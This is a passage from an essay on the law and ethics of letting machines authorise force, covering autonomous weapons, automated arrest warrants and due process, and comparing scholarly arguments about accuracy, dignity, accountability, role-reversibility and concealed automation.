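Even if military lawyers checked every order against the standards of administrative law before it went out, it would still seem to matter whether a soldier or a weapon received the order, because a soldier might be revolted and refuse. Lieblich and Benvenisti's account implies that it should not matter, since the lawyers would already have exercised all the discretion that the account requires. Just Security discusses a roughly similar case, in which a former legal adviser to Shin Bet, Israel's security service, wrote that a "black flag" had marked an order to Israeli pilots, meaning that they should have refused it. This implied that the military's lawyers had approved a manifestly unlawful order.

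This is a good objection to placing the full duty on everyone who carries out force, but a weaker one to placing it on whoever authorises the force. The person who gives an order must still consider its merits, even if the order may excuse the recipient from doing so. If a commander considers a particular target and orders an attack, a human has authorised the force, and it may not matter much whether a pilot or a machine delivers it. The harder case is an open order, such as one to attack any enemy vehicle in a valley. A soldier who receives that order needs discretion after all, because the soldier has to choose the targets. An autonomous weapon used in the soldier's place would have to make the same choice.

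If soldiers differ from weapons because they have feelings, the harm those feelings cause must also count against soldiers. Revulsion may stop a soldier from carrying out an order that lawyers approved, but fear and anger also lead soldiers to kill people they were not ordered to kill. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately, is immune to negative emotions and reliably turns thought into action. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

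### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that, as Heller predicts, autonomous weapons can follow the laws of war at least as well as people can. They then look for an objection that would still hold.

They do not think arguments like Asaro's provide one. They see no clear moral difference between a soldier's decision to fire and the decisions of the people who program and deploy a weapon that makes only lawful attacks on legitimate targets. The difference is even less clear to them if the soldier is firing at coordinates sent by a distant command centre.

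Their own objection begins with the fact that the laws of war allow soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. They take an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. A half-dressed enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

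Other writers take stories like this to show the value of compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky instead value Orwell's freedom to choose, which would have mattered even if he had held his fire on a whim. They connect this freedom to the human dignity of both the soldier and the target, who can still hope that someone will hold back. They also argue that if a weapon attacks whenever it lawfully can, it turns a legal permission into something like a standing instruction, and that an army of such weapons might use all the force the law allows, all the time, against every legitimate target.

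This identifies something that could be lost, but it is an odd account of due process. The procedures in Magna Carta were meant to protect people from the whims of the powerful, and it is hard to see how anyone could be owed the possibility of a whim. A choice to spare someone can also be unfair, even if, as a defender would point out, the law limits the force a soldier may use and his choice can only reduce it. A police officer who lets off people from his own neighbourhood and arrests everyone else may be acting within his powers each time.

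Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the objection would also be weaker if engineers built weapons that held back as people sometimes do, although that restraint would itself follow a program. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons. Still, some forms of restraint seem fairly ordinary. A commander could set a weapon to hold fire against anyone who was not an immediate threat, and this might save more lives than soldiers' occasional reluctance to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the objection, an exception that Asaro's principle doesn't include.

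Shany and Shereshevsky also differ from Asaro on systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. They say that their objection does not apply to these systems, even if the person defers heavily to the machine, because what matters to them is the formal ability to refuse. They point out that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for choices made under severe pressure. By this standard, the magistrate who signs every warrant unread has kept her freedom of choice, though she would fail Asaro's test. Her formal power to refuse gives the householder only a small chance that the magistrate will one day look at an application.

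### Four grounds for a right to a human decision

Most people against whom a state uses force are not on a battlefield. In his 2020 law review article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers the use of machine-learning tools in more ordinary decisions, including those about bail, sentencing and welfare. These tools find patterns in past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones.

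Every such tool already involves people, who choose its data, train it and adjust it, so a right to *some* human involvement would be worthless. Huq concludes that the right must mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it. He considers four possible grounds for such a right.

**Accuracy.** American due process law requires a procedure that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, not one that gets every decision right. For tasks that either a person or a machine could do, Huq reads the evidence as showing that the machine often makes fewer mistakes. He cites Richard Berk and colleagues, who estimated that relying on a model's forecasts could cut repeat offending among defendants accused of domestic violence and then released from 20 to 10 per cent. He also notes that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. A tool's errors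 may fall more heavily on one racial group, which he regards as a serious problem, but going back to human deciders could produce the same pattern with more errors.

A person affected by a decision may have an interest in taking part in it. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest for its own sake, or that a human decider always shows more respect than a machine. Being judged by an official in a few minutes may humiliate a welfare claimant more than being judged by a computer. The person might also hope that a human would show mercy, but by definition nobody has a right to mercy.

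The more practical interest is in giving reasons. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should be able to reach such a person.

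Huq answers that human review also creates mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from what was effectively a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. When probation officers overrode the scores of risk-assessment tools, their predictions became less accurate. Limiting review to people who have lost would not necessarily help, since those who appeal may be the ones with money and confidence, and some will be lying. If a tool regularly misses facts that matter, Huq would rather fix it for everybody.

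I think this evidence shows less than Huq needs. The probation officers were adjusting scores on their own judgement, whereas Catherine Taylor had information that the system lacked. A study of the officers' overrides is not evidence about whether people decide worse after hearing from someone who can point to a specific error in the record. But Taylor's case may no longer require a human reviewer. Huq was writing about tools with a fixed set of inputs, and a newer system could read her explanation in her own words and check the record again. She most clearly needed a reviewer who could take in new facts and change the result.

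**The way the state acts.** Some people think that the state must always have reasons for what it does to them, and that an algorithm gives none. Huq replies that officials often give none either. Judges overrule objections without explanation, and the Supreme Court declines most appeals in the same way. In any case, the designers of a tool have reasons for the way it treats people, and they settle them beforehand. (Lieblich would call this binding one's discretion in advance. What troubles him reassures Huq, who thinks that reasons fixed in code are harder to manipulate afterwards.)

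A related thought is that the state should judge people as individuals and not by statistics about people like them. Huq accepts a limited version of this. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what the screen was showing. Huq sees nothing wrong with using statistical evidence like the owner's for predictions, as in a bail decision. It is less suitable for establishing what someone did, because a penalty that does not depend on a person's conduct will not deter anyone, and perhaps because it is wrong to blame people on that basis.

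Requiring evidence about the individual matters a good deal for force, since an arrest warrant usually alleges that a particular person did a particular thing. But the requirement applies to the evidence, whoever assesses it. A machine can meet it by working from a witness statement, and a magistrate can breach it by issuing a warrant because of the suspect's neighbourhood.

**Effects on society.** Human decisions are slow and expensive, which may limit how much power a state uses. Huq takes this most seriously for armed drones. He says one might plausibly speak of an obligation to keep a person in the process if doing so meant fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. This concession is important for a report about force, although the obligation would disappear if another limit on strikes worked as well. He gives less weight to the other social effects. People may trust machines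 too readily, but frequent audits could deal with that. Machine learning may shift power towards governments and large companies, but he doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human reviewer. Human deciders also help the law develop, because they can revise its aims as new cases arise, but other institutions could do this too.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must meet the ordinary standards of its industry. He presents the idea as tentative and leaves open what more due process, privacy and equality would require. He has in mind systematic improvements, such as testing and auditing the tool. Someone in Catherine Taylor's position could therefore complain that the system was badly made. Her recourse is less clear if the system was well made and still got her case wrong,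 since Huq says that an error does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. People may tolerate that answer about a housing application, but it is harder to give to someone whose door the police have just broken down, and it cannot be given to someone killed by mistake.

Huq does not want machines to decide everything. In 2020 he thought they could not make decisions with an ethical element, then or in the foreseeable future, which ruled them out for much of what courts do. But he presented this as a technical limit. Language models can now argue about ethical questions and reach conclusions on them, so anyone who follows his reasoning has to ask how well they do it. He gives no principle for reserving these decisions for people if machines turn out to make them well.

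### A human judge as a core feature

The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale counts judgment by a human as one of four core features of due process, along with a chance to explain one's case, an explanation of the judgment and a way to appeal. His main addition to the elements in *Goldberg* is the requirement that the decider be human.

Huq follows Judge Friendly in asking whether each additional safeguard does enough good to justify its burdens, and a human reviewer who introduces more errors than she removes will fail that test. Few people would apply the test to every part of due process. A court that stopped hearing defendants because their testimony made verdicts slightly less accurate would seem to have misunderstood what a trial is for. If a human judge is a core feature of due process, as the hearing is, then Huq's evidence about overrides is irrelevant.

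It is harder to establish whether the human judge belongs on the list. The uses of the other three features are easy to state. A defendant who can speak may correct a mistake, reasons show what there is to challenge, and an appeal gives someone the chance to correct the decision. One could argue that the human judge makes these three possible, because only a person can listen, explain and reconsider. That argument was strong when computers could do none of these things in ordinary language. It is weaker now, and depends on how well the available systems perform. If it fails, the human judge needs a separate justification for being on the list, and Anderson and Waxman's remark then applies to that requirement as much as to Asaro.

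That remark doesn't favour either side. Huq mentions the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part in its procedures as responsible equals. If this means that a state is legitimate only when people can take part in that way, Huq admits that legal examples probably cannot refute it, but he doesn't find it compelling. Even if Allan is right, his claim is about what the citizen gets to do, so one would still have to show that nobody can take part as an equal in a procedure where a machine decides.

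## Whether dignity or equality requires a human decider

The arguments so far treat a human decider as part of a fair procedure. Other writers think that letting a machine authorise force wrongs the person the force is used against, however fair the procedure is. They appeal to that person's dignity, to equality between judge and judged, or to the need for someone to be accountable for the decision. Several of them would keep a human decider even if a machine made fewer mistakes, so they need to justify that choice to the people harmed by the additional mistakes.

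Suppose police apply for 1,000 warrants to break into a home and arrest someone. A magistrate would wrongly approve five of them and a program would wrongly approve two. Assume for now that they are equally good in every other respect. Choosing the magistrate then means that three more people face force that nobody should have authorised. Three is a net figure, because the program's two mistakes might fall on people whom the magistrate would have protected, in which case switching to the program would spare five people and harm two others.

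### What a machine cannot grasp

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, reported on autonomous weapons to the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2013 as Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asks whether machines can choose targets as well as people, and then whether they should. He expected machines to meet the legal rules on targeting more often as technology improved, but he thought no weapon should kill people without meaningful human control, even if using it would save lives.

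His main reason is that a machine lacks an understanding of the importance of a life and what it means to take one. He admits that some people lack it too, but says that machines "by their very nature can never have it". Every life is unique, so each decision to kill is a new one, and somebody has to think about whether that killing is necessary. The people who program or activate an autonomous weapon cannot do that, because they do not yet know the circumstances in which it will fire.

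Heyns compares this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think such a penalty violates the right to life, even if executions are sometimes lawful, because judges must be able to consider the individual case. He finds the same fault in a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

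Heyns also thinks that the target of an autonomous weapon loses any hope of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns concedes that few people in war get such a chance.

His requirement is nevertheless looser than Asaro's. He asks only for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not for a human decision about every shot. He could even accept a weapon that people only programmed and could override, provided that events moved slowly enough for them to do so. He might therefore accept a program that approved warrants if a magistrate had a day to stop each one, although many people would say that the program had made the decision.

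### Why policing is different

Heyns held his view more strongly about the police. The laws of war let a soldier attack someone for being an enemy fighter, even if that person isn't threatening anyone at the time. Human rights law requires the police to wait until killing is the only way to save another life. A decision made in advance therefore leaves out much more of what a police officer has to consider than of what a soldier does.

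The University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014) records further reasons he gave to the UN General Assembly. Police must use the least force each case requires, even when that force is unlikely to kill. They are also supposed to help people who need it. And the state's relationship with the people it protects, including the suspect behind the door, is very different from its relationship with its enemies in a war.

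Heyns objected partly to distance. He told the Assembly that even an armed drone under a person's remote control could hardly do what police officers are meant to do, so a human decider does not solve the problem. The problem also need not arise when a program approves a warrant and constables carry it out, because they can still knock first, use no more force than they need and call an ambulance. His argument about policing therefore counts more heavily against machines that carry out force than against machines that only authorise it.

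### Real soldiers

Heller's complaint about idealised soldiers also applies to these arguments. He says very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, because most are trying to stay alive. Distance does not reliably make people more thoughtful. He quotes a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game and said it could "get a little bloodthirsty". Modern armies also do not usually know whom they are killing. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below, and most American drone strikes have hit groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern.

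He doubts that the victims would care much either. Someone hit by a missile can't tell whether a person or a computer launched it. If they could tell, they might even prefer the computer, since it may be worse to be killed by someone who could have taken pity on you and didn't.

Heyns can reply that a person at least has the capacity to understand. But that capacity does little for the victim if the person doesn't use it, just as a magistrate's legal training does little for a householder whose file she never opens.

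The comparison with bombers is less persuasive outside war, because bombing is already impersonal, whereas a magistrate is supposed to read about one named suspect. But a program could read the same file, which weakens the comparison with a mandatory death penalty, which is objectionable because it stops anyone from considering the individual. Critics can still object that the program does not understand what it reads. If so, that is a real difference, but it is not obvious that the householder has a right to be understood as well as a right to the correct decision.

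In the warrant case, the argument requires the state to keep the magistrate, or at least a magistrate with a working veto, regardless of what happens to the three extra victims. Heyns openly acknowledges this kind of loss. He says people already refuse to use every available means to save lives, since torture is wrong even when it would stop a bomb, and privacy limits mass surveillance even when more of it would expose a plot.

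Torture is not a very close parallel, though, because it sacrifices one person for the sake of others. A ban on warrant software would protect the dignity of anyone the police might suspect, but it would also expose those same people to a higher risk of a wrongful raid. Each of them might sensibly choose the program. Heyns has another answer that does not depend on individual cases. He fears that if machines do the killing for centuries, people will have less reason to prevent wars. That worry is serious for armies of autonomous weapons but much weaker for arrest warrants.

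### Respect between killer and killed

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks to the relationship between the people attacking and the people attacked to explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that anything we intentionally do to someone, even in war, must be aimed at them as a person. A soldier who holds fire because someone is a civilian acknowledges that the civilian has a right not to be attacked. If a robot picks the target, there seems to be nobody who decides whether the target should live or die, and so nobody who could show this respect.

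The obvious objection is that the robot is a tool and the officer who launches it does the killing. Sparrow largely accepts this. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates is unlikely to know who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. If they can have a relationship of respect with their victims, it is hard to see why the officer who launches a robot cannot. But he notes that the more a weapon's admirers praise its independent judgement, the harder it is to think of it as a mere tool. The comparison may also make people more uneasy about mines.

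He therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what people at the time think. He says most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for that person's life. If so, the officer does have a relationship with the victim, but a disrespectful one.

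Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons would like. The case depends on public opinion, which can change. If people came to see a careful program as a sign that the state was making an effort for them, and a tired magistrate as a sign that it wasn't, the same reasoning would count against the magistrate.

He also discusses a case much like the warrants case. Nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, he says, on the grounds that others usually kill three. People are able and free not to do it at all, so the standard is perfection, even if they seldom reach it. An official who defended the program by saying that it wronged only two people in a thousand would get the same response. Heller quotes Sparrow as conceding a strong case for weapons that kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but in the original the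 sentence is part of an account of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's views, and Sparrow goes on to call the reasoning controversial.

Insisting on perfection is reasonable when a magistrate does not bother to read the file. It is less reasonable if all five mistakes were honest, say because a witness lied convincingly, since the magistrate had no real power to avoid them. And an official who knowingly uses a less accurate method when a more accurate one is available begins to look negligent too.

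### Trading places with the judge

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue from equality that people who judge others in a democracy must be people who could themselves be judged. They call this role-reversibility, and add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that the neighbour might one day serve on the jury at the juror's own trial. This gives judgement a feeling of "there but for the grace of god", and makes the verdict something that citizens impose on themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson acknowledge that juries did not begin for this reason, but think it is among the best reasons for keeping them.

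The maxim that justice must be seen to be done excludes software only if combined with a further premise. Role-reversibility, the requirement that whoever decides could also be subject to such a decision, supplies one, because a program that sends people to prison can never go to prison itself.

Their main example is the criminal trial, but most uses of force involve no trial. The principle extends fairly easily to an arrest warrant. The magistrate lives under the same criminal law as the suspect, and another magistrate could approve a raid on her house. A police inspector who authorises a forced entry is in the same position. One difference from a trial is that the suspect is not there to remind the magistrate, who hears only from the police, that they live under the same law.

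The principle fits some other kinds of force badly. A citizen who orders a foreigner's deportation could never be deported on the same grounds. In a war between similar armies, each side can kill the other, which is a rough sort of reversibility, but an officer who directs a drone from another continent is in little danger from the people it attacks. The two sides in a war also don't govern themselves together, so neither can treat the other's decisions as self-rule. Applied strictly, the principle would rule out many decisions that humans make now. If it allows those decisions because the decider is at least human, it no longer depends on whether the decider and the person subjected to force could trade places.

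Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes the best objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, which a society with machine judges might achieve in other ways. It could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for artificial ones. If the point is, for instance, to stop powerful people from imposing burdens they would never accept for themselves, the law could require the warrant program to handle applications against ministers, judges and police chiefs in exactly the same way as everyone else's. The people who chose the program would then risk bearing those burdens themselves, even though the program would still have nothing to lose.

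Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, defend the principle by connecting it with mercy. They say that being able to imagine yourself in the defendant's place makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. That may be a good reason to want human judges at sentencing, but it does not help much with the warrants. Mercy is for people against whom the law permits force, whereas the three extra victims needed someone to notice a mistake. If fellow feeling makes magistrates more careful about weak applications, the figure of five already includes that benefit.

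Still, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would keep human judgement in some areas even if machines were better "in every utilitarian sense", so they have to accept the harm to the three. They could tell the three that they suffered at the hands of equals, from a risk that everybody shares. That is a respectable answer if everybody does share the risk. But if the police raid mostly poor districts and the magistrates live elsewhere, the victims will hardly ever be magistrates or their neighbours, so the equality is mostly formal.

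### Someone to answer for it

Heyns regards accountability as part of the right to life, so a state can violate that right by failing to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing. Fining or jailing a robot would be pointless. He also thinks somebody should feel the weight of a killing even when it is lawful, and that societies learn to avoid war partly because people carry that weight and pass it on to their children.

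Heller replies that people often escape responsibility too. A soldier who kills a small child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The useful comparison is therefore between how many blameless disasters soldiers cause and how many machines would cause. Having many people involved in building and using a weapon can even make it easier to hold someone responsible. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for army ones and kills several police officers, the commander who activated it may have known nothing about the defect, but a court could convict the programmer who did.

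His point applies to the warrants. Suppose nobody is to blame for either of the program's two mistakes. The magistrate makes five mistakes, so she leaves fewer victims with nobody to blame only if she is at fault in at least four of them. If she is usually careful and most of her mistakes come from misleading evidence, the program does better by this measure too.

Defenders of answerability could object that blame is too narrow a measure. A magistrate who made an honest mistake can still face the victim, explain what she was thinking, apologise and do better next time. This is worth something, although the three extra victims would presumably have preferred to avoid the mistake. Victims also cannot always find out who signed the warrant or get her to talk to them.

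The state might meet the demand by naming a responsible person in advance. Heller favours something close to this, "meaningful human certification". Before anyone uses an autonomous weapon, people choose a lawful class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They do this away from the battlefield, with time to think, so they should make fewer errors than someone approving each shot under fire. Similarly, for the warrants, a named official would test the program, certify it and sign a public statement accepting responsibility for it.

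This would clearly improve on a system in which everyone blames the supplier. Victims would know where to complain, and the government could dismiss the official if she had been careless. But she may have been very careful. She expected about two wrongful approvals in every thousand, based on her tests, but couldn't know which they would be. She certified the program because the alternative would have produced five. Punishing her for those two would make her a scapegoat. Heyns ties responsibility to control, and by that standard naming her as the responsible official means little unless she can also see the program's errors, suspend it and reverse its decisions.

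Even with those powers, she would answer only for the decision to use the program, and nobody would answer for the decision to raid a particular house. That should satisfy anyone who wants answerability so that victims receive compensation and someone fixes the system, but not someone who thinks a person must have considered the householder before the police broke down the door. This second objection is the dignity argument again, because it no longer concerns having someone to blame afterwards.

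### Restriction instead of prohibition

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons may offend against dignity but thinks that dignity can also require an army to use them. He calls this position Weak Restrictionism and contrasts it with Prohibitionism, the view that dignity always forbids their use.

Kahn argues from three cases about an officer, Gamma, who is fighting a just war and needs to capture a position. In the first, the only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while an autonomous weapon can tell civilians from fighters with great accuracy. Kahn thinks Gamma may use the weapon. In the second, capturing the position will also prevent large-scale atrocities, and Kahn thinks Gamma must use the weapon. In the third, the soldiers are good ones who are unlikely to attack civilians but are still less accurate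 than the weapon. Kahn thinks Gamma must again use the weapon, unless something else counts against doing so. The third case is the most important here because it does not depend on comparing the weapon with bad soldiers.

To explain these judgements, Kahn distinguishes basic from non-basic dignity. Torture and slavery violate basic dignity because they attack a person's ability to direct their own life. He thinks failing to protect civilians when one could is probably the same kind of violation. If using a machine expresses contempt for enemy fighters, that is also bad, but the contempt does not in itself take away anyone's ability to live as they choose. For Kahn, preventing violations of basic dignity almost always comes first.

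His ranking matters because far more people have the lesser complaint. Suppose the magistrate and the program would each approve 800 of the 1,000 applications. The program would subject two people to force by mistake, but it would authorise force against all 800, and if Heyns is right, all of them can object to a machine doing so. If these objections could be added together, they would outweigh the magistrate's three extra victims as long as each objection was more than about 1/267 as bad as a wrongful raid, which is not an absurd estimate. Kahn rules out this sort of addition, so on his view the three come first and the state should choose the program.

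The argument then depends on which complaints count as basic, a distinction he admits he has only sketched. Heyns would deny that being killed by a machine's decision is a lesser complaint. A wrongful arrest that lasts a few hours may not destroy the victim's ability to direct their life, so the ranking is more convincing when the three extra victims are killed than when they are briefly detained.

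For warrants, at least, the state could require both the program and the magistrate to approve a raid, instead of choosing between them. A wrongful raid would then happen only if both made the same mistake, so there could be no more than two in a thousand, and fewer if the magistrate caught any of the program's errors. Letting her overrule the program in either direction could add wrongful raids, because she could approve ones it had rejected. Heyns should welcome a requirement for both approvals, since he thinks there may be a duty to use accurate machines that remain under meaningful human control.

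The drawback is that more applications would fail, including some that should have succeeded, so some dangerous people would stay free. Soldiers under attack would often have no time for a second opinion. The magistrate would also have to keep reading the files. If she came to sign whatever the program approved, the number of wrongful raids would stay at two, but her approval would be a formality.

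## When a human only appears to decide, or decides unseen

A magistrate who signs whatever the program approves still affects what happens at the door, because her name is on the warrant and the people inside will probably assume that she read about them. Even if they are wrong, their assumption satisfies the weak appearance requirement.

### The case for a staged decision

Of the same 1,000 applications, the program approves 800. Suppose one household in a hundred would resist officers who brought a computer's warrant but would open the door to officers who brought a magistrate's. Printing a magistrate's name on the program's warrants would then prevent eight struggles, some of which might end with someone hurt. If the decision were staged this way, there would be fewer struggles than if the program decided openly, and three fewer wrongful raids than if a magistrate did. If only injuries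 and mistakes count, the staged decision is the best of the three.

Caring about appearances isn't necessarily silly. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a doctor who appeared on a robot's video screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The patient's family was upset, and one woman said such news should come from "a human being and not a machine". The doctor was human, but delivering the news by video still hurt people. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that a human front may help people get used to an automated system, which could justify keeping the front, but only for a while.

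But the family seems to have wanted a person in the room, and the police can provide that honestly. An officer can stand at the door, explain that software approved the warrant, and listen to the answer. This might prevent some of the eight struggles. To prevent the rest, the state would have to pretend that a person made the decision, and people would stay calm because they believed something untrue.

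### What the householder and the public lose

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the human front a "bait-and-switch", because it soothes people who have a grievance without giving them anyone who can act on it. With a warrant, it may also lead them to complain about the wrong thing. Suppose the program sent the police to the wrong house because it relied on an out-of-date address. A householder who thinks a magistrate read the file will complain that she was careless, or that the police misled her, and he will ask for her notes. He has no reason to ask about the address database, or whether the same fault sent officers to other homes, so even a conscientious appeal court may consider the wrong mistake.

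They also think that people misled in this way may suffer an injury to their dignity, which is harder to define. Part of the injury is the unpleasant feeling of having been fooled, which a householder who never finds out won't have. But he may write the magistrate a careful letter about his circumstances, not knowing that she has never heard of him. Many people would say the state has wronged him whether or not he learns the truth. This objection differs from Heyns's because it concerns the lie and not the machine, so a warrant that openly named the software would avoid it.

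The public also loses its say over the automation. Voters who believe that magistrates approve every warrant cannot object to the software, ask who supplied it, or vote for more of it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that the appearance of human control may lead people to accept automation they ought to refuse. They don't rule out staging altogether, but they point out that nobody can weigh a deception's harms against its benefits without knowing about it. Officials could weigh them on the public's behalf, but they would be judging an arrangement that saves them money and spares them complaints.

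Google faced a mild version of this objection in 2018, when it demonstrated Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked a haircut in a voice full of pauses and "mm-hmm"s. Critics called this deceptive, and Google promised that a later version would tell people it was a machine. Once a system tells people this, its human voice is only a style of speech, and much of the objection goes away.

A staged warrant can't be rescued like that, because it works only while the staging stays secret. Once a newspaper reported it, a magistrate's name would reassure far fewer people, even when a magistrate really had read the warrant. The eight struggles would resume, probably along with others.

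### Would it survive being announced?

Immanuel Kant turned this kind of weakness into a moral test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. In Kant's examples, a maxim fails because announcing it would defeat its purpose. Passing the test does not show that an action is right.

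Staging a human decision seems to fail at once, because a government could not announce that it puts magistrates' names on the software's warrants to make people think a magistrate decided. If it announced this, people would stop thinking so.

Some decent plans fail in the same way. If the police announced that they would raid the local mafia on Tuesday, its members would stay away. The usual solution is to state the principle more generally. The police can announce that they keep the dates of raids secret without spoiling the raids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries a similar move on an example from the philosopher David Luban, in which courts aim at peace but let people think they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings more readily. The courts could not announce that, but they might be able to announce that authorities sometimes pursue one legitimate goal by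 letting people think they are pursuing another.

If a government announced that some official decisions only appear to be made by humans, the effect would differ from announcing that the police keep the dates of raids secret. A gangster who knows the dates are secret still doesn't know when the police will come, so the announcement doesn't spoil the surprise. But a householder who knows that some warrants carry the name of a magistrate who didn't decide them has a reason to doubt the name on his own. He might not doubt it much if such warrants were very rare, but a warrant office that used software would issue them every day.

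It is also not obvious that a plan must be unjust if publicity would defeat it. Luban suggests that the defeat counts against the plan only if it happens at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. If householders would resist a computer's warrant out of a baseless dislike of computers, their resistance is little evidence of injustice. If they would resist because nobody had considered their case, their reason is better, but Asaro and Huq disagree about whether they are entitled to a human decider. Whichever of them is right, somebody who would accept a warrant from software can still object to a false name on it. The test therefore does count against staging, though mainly because of the ordinary objection to lying.

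John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. He thought everyone should know the principles of justice that govern their society, and know that everyone else knows them. This excludes principles that succeed only if some people stay ignorant. One argument for this requirement is that people cannot freely accept a constraint they do not understand. Another is that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just, which makes those institutions more stable. A defender of staging might borrow the argument from stability, because a magistrate's name can win support too. But on Rawls's view, people must still support the institution when they know how it works. He was writing about the basic principles of a society, so his view applies to a warrant office only by analogy.

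Some philosophers reject the whole idea. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should be kept fairly quiet. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They also attack Hooker's view that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance, and Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality*. Sidgwick's argument fits staged warrants badly. He thought an occasional lie might be acceptable, but that general lying would be a disaster. The warrant office would lie hundreds of times, and every clerk, police officer and programmer who knew would have to keep quiet.

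### Whether publicity is worth its cost

Kogelmann raises more practical doubts in *Secret Government*, arguing that many arguments for transparency are weak and that, where they are compelling, the downsides are just as serious. One chapter, *Seeing Justice Done* (2021), applies Lord Hewart's maxim to the distribution of wealth and opportunity. Kogelmann finds good arguments that people should be able to see that a distribution is just, but "seeing" this can be understood in many ways, each with serious drawbacks. In *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), he considers Rawls's demand that citizens know what their fellow citizens believe about justice. He thinks this knowledge would help unite a diverse society, but the mechanisms he can propose for producing it are "deeply imperfect".

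Some of the drawbacks of openness are easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that experts are less willing to disagree with a respected colleague when the minutes will be published. James Madison said that the delegates who drafted the US Constitution could change their minds because they met in private. A panel of magistrates might likewise become more timid or more stubborn if the public could watch it deliberate.

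Drawbacks like these are a good reason to let magistrates think in private, but not much of a reason to conceal whether a magistrate was involved. The strict appearance requirement can be satisfied without a camera in the magistrate's office. Telling a householder truthfully whether a magistrate or software decided does little harm in itself, and the main drawback is that he may dislike the answer.

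Kogelmann's chapter *Government House Moral Theory* (2021) comes closer to defending staging. He tries to support the claim that officials must never hide the real reasons and moral theories behind their policies, using arguments from Bernard Williams, a fierce critic of secret utilitarianism, and concludes that none of them succeeds. If officials may hide their reasons, one can fairly ask why they should not also be allowed to hide who decided.

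A citizen can probably judge a tax by what it does, whatever moral theory the minister privately holds, but a householder who wants to find the error in a warrant needs to know how the decision was made. One can therefore accept Kogelmann's conclusion about policy and still think the state owes the householder the truth about his warrant. An official who gives false reasons for a particular arrest does the same kind of damage as one who gives a false name, because in both cases the appeal will be about something that did not happen.

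### When a person decides behind a machine

The opposite arrangement, in which a magistrate reads the file but the form looks automatic, is less serious because the householder has received a human decision, even if he doesn't know it. But he may still complain to the wrong people. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of social media companies, whose users blame automation for decisions made by large numbers of human reviewers. They describe this as close to ironic, because real automation might sometimes fix the problem.

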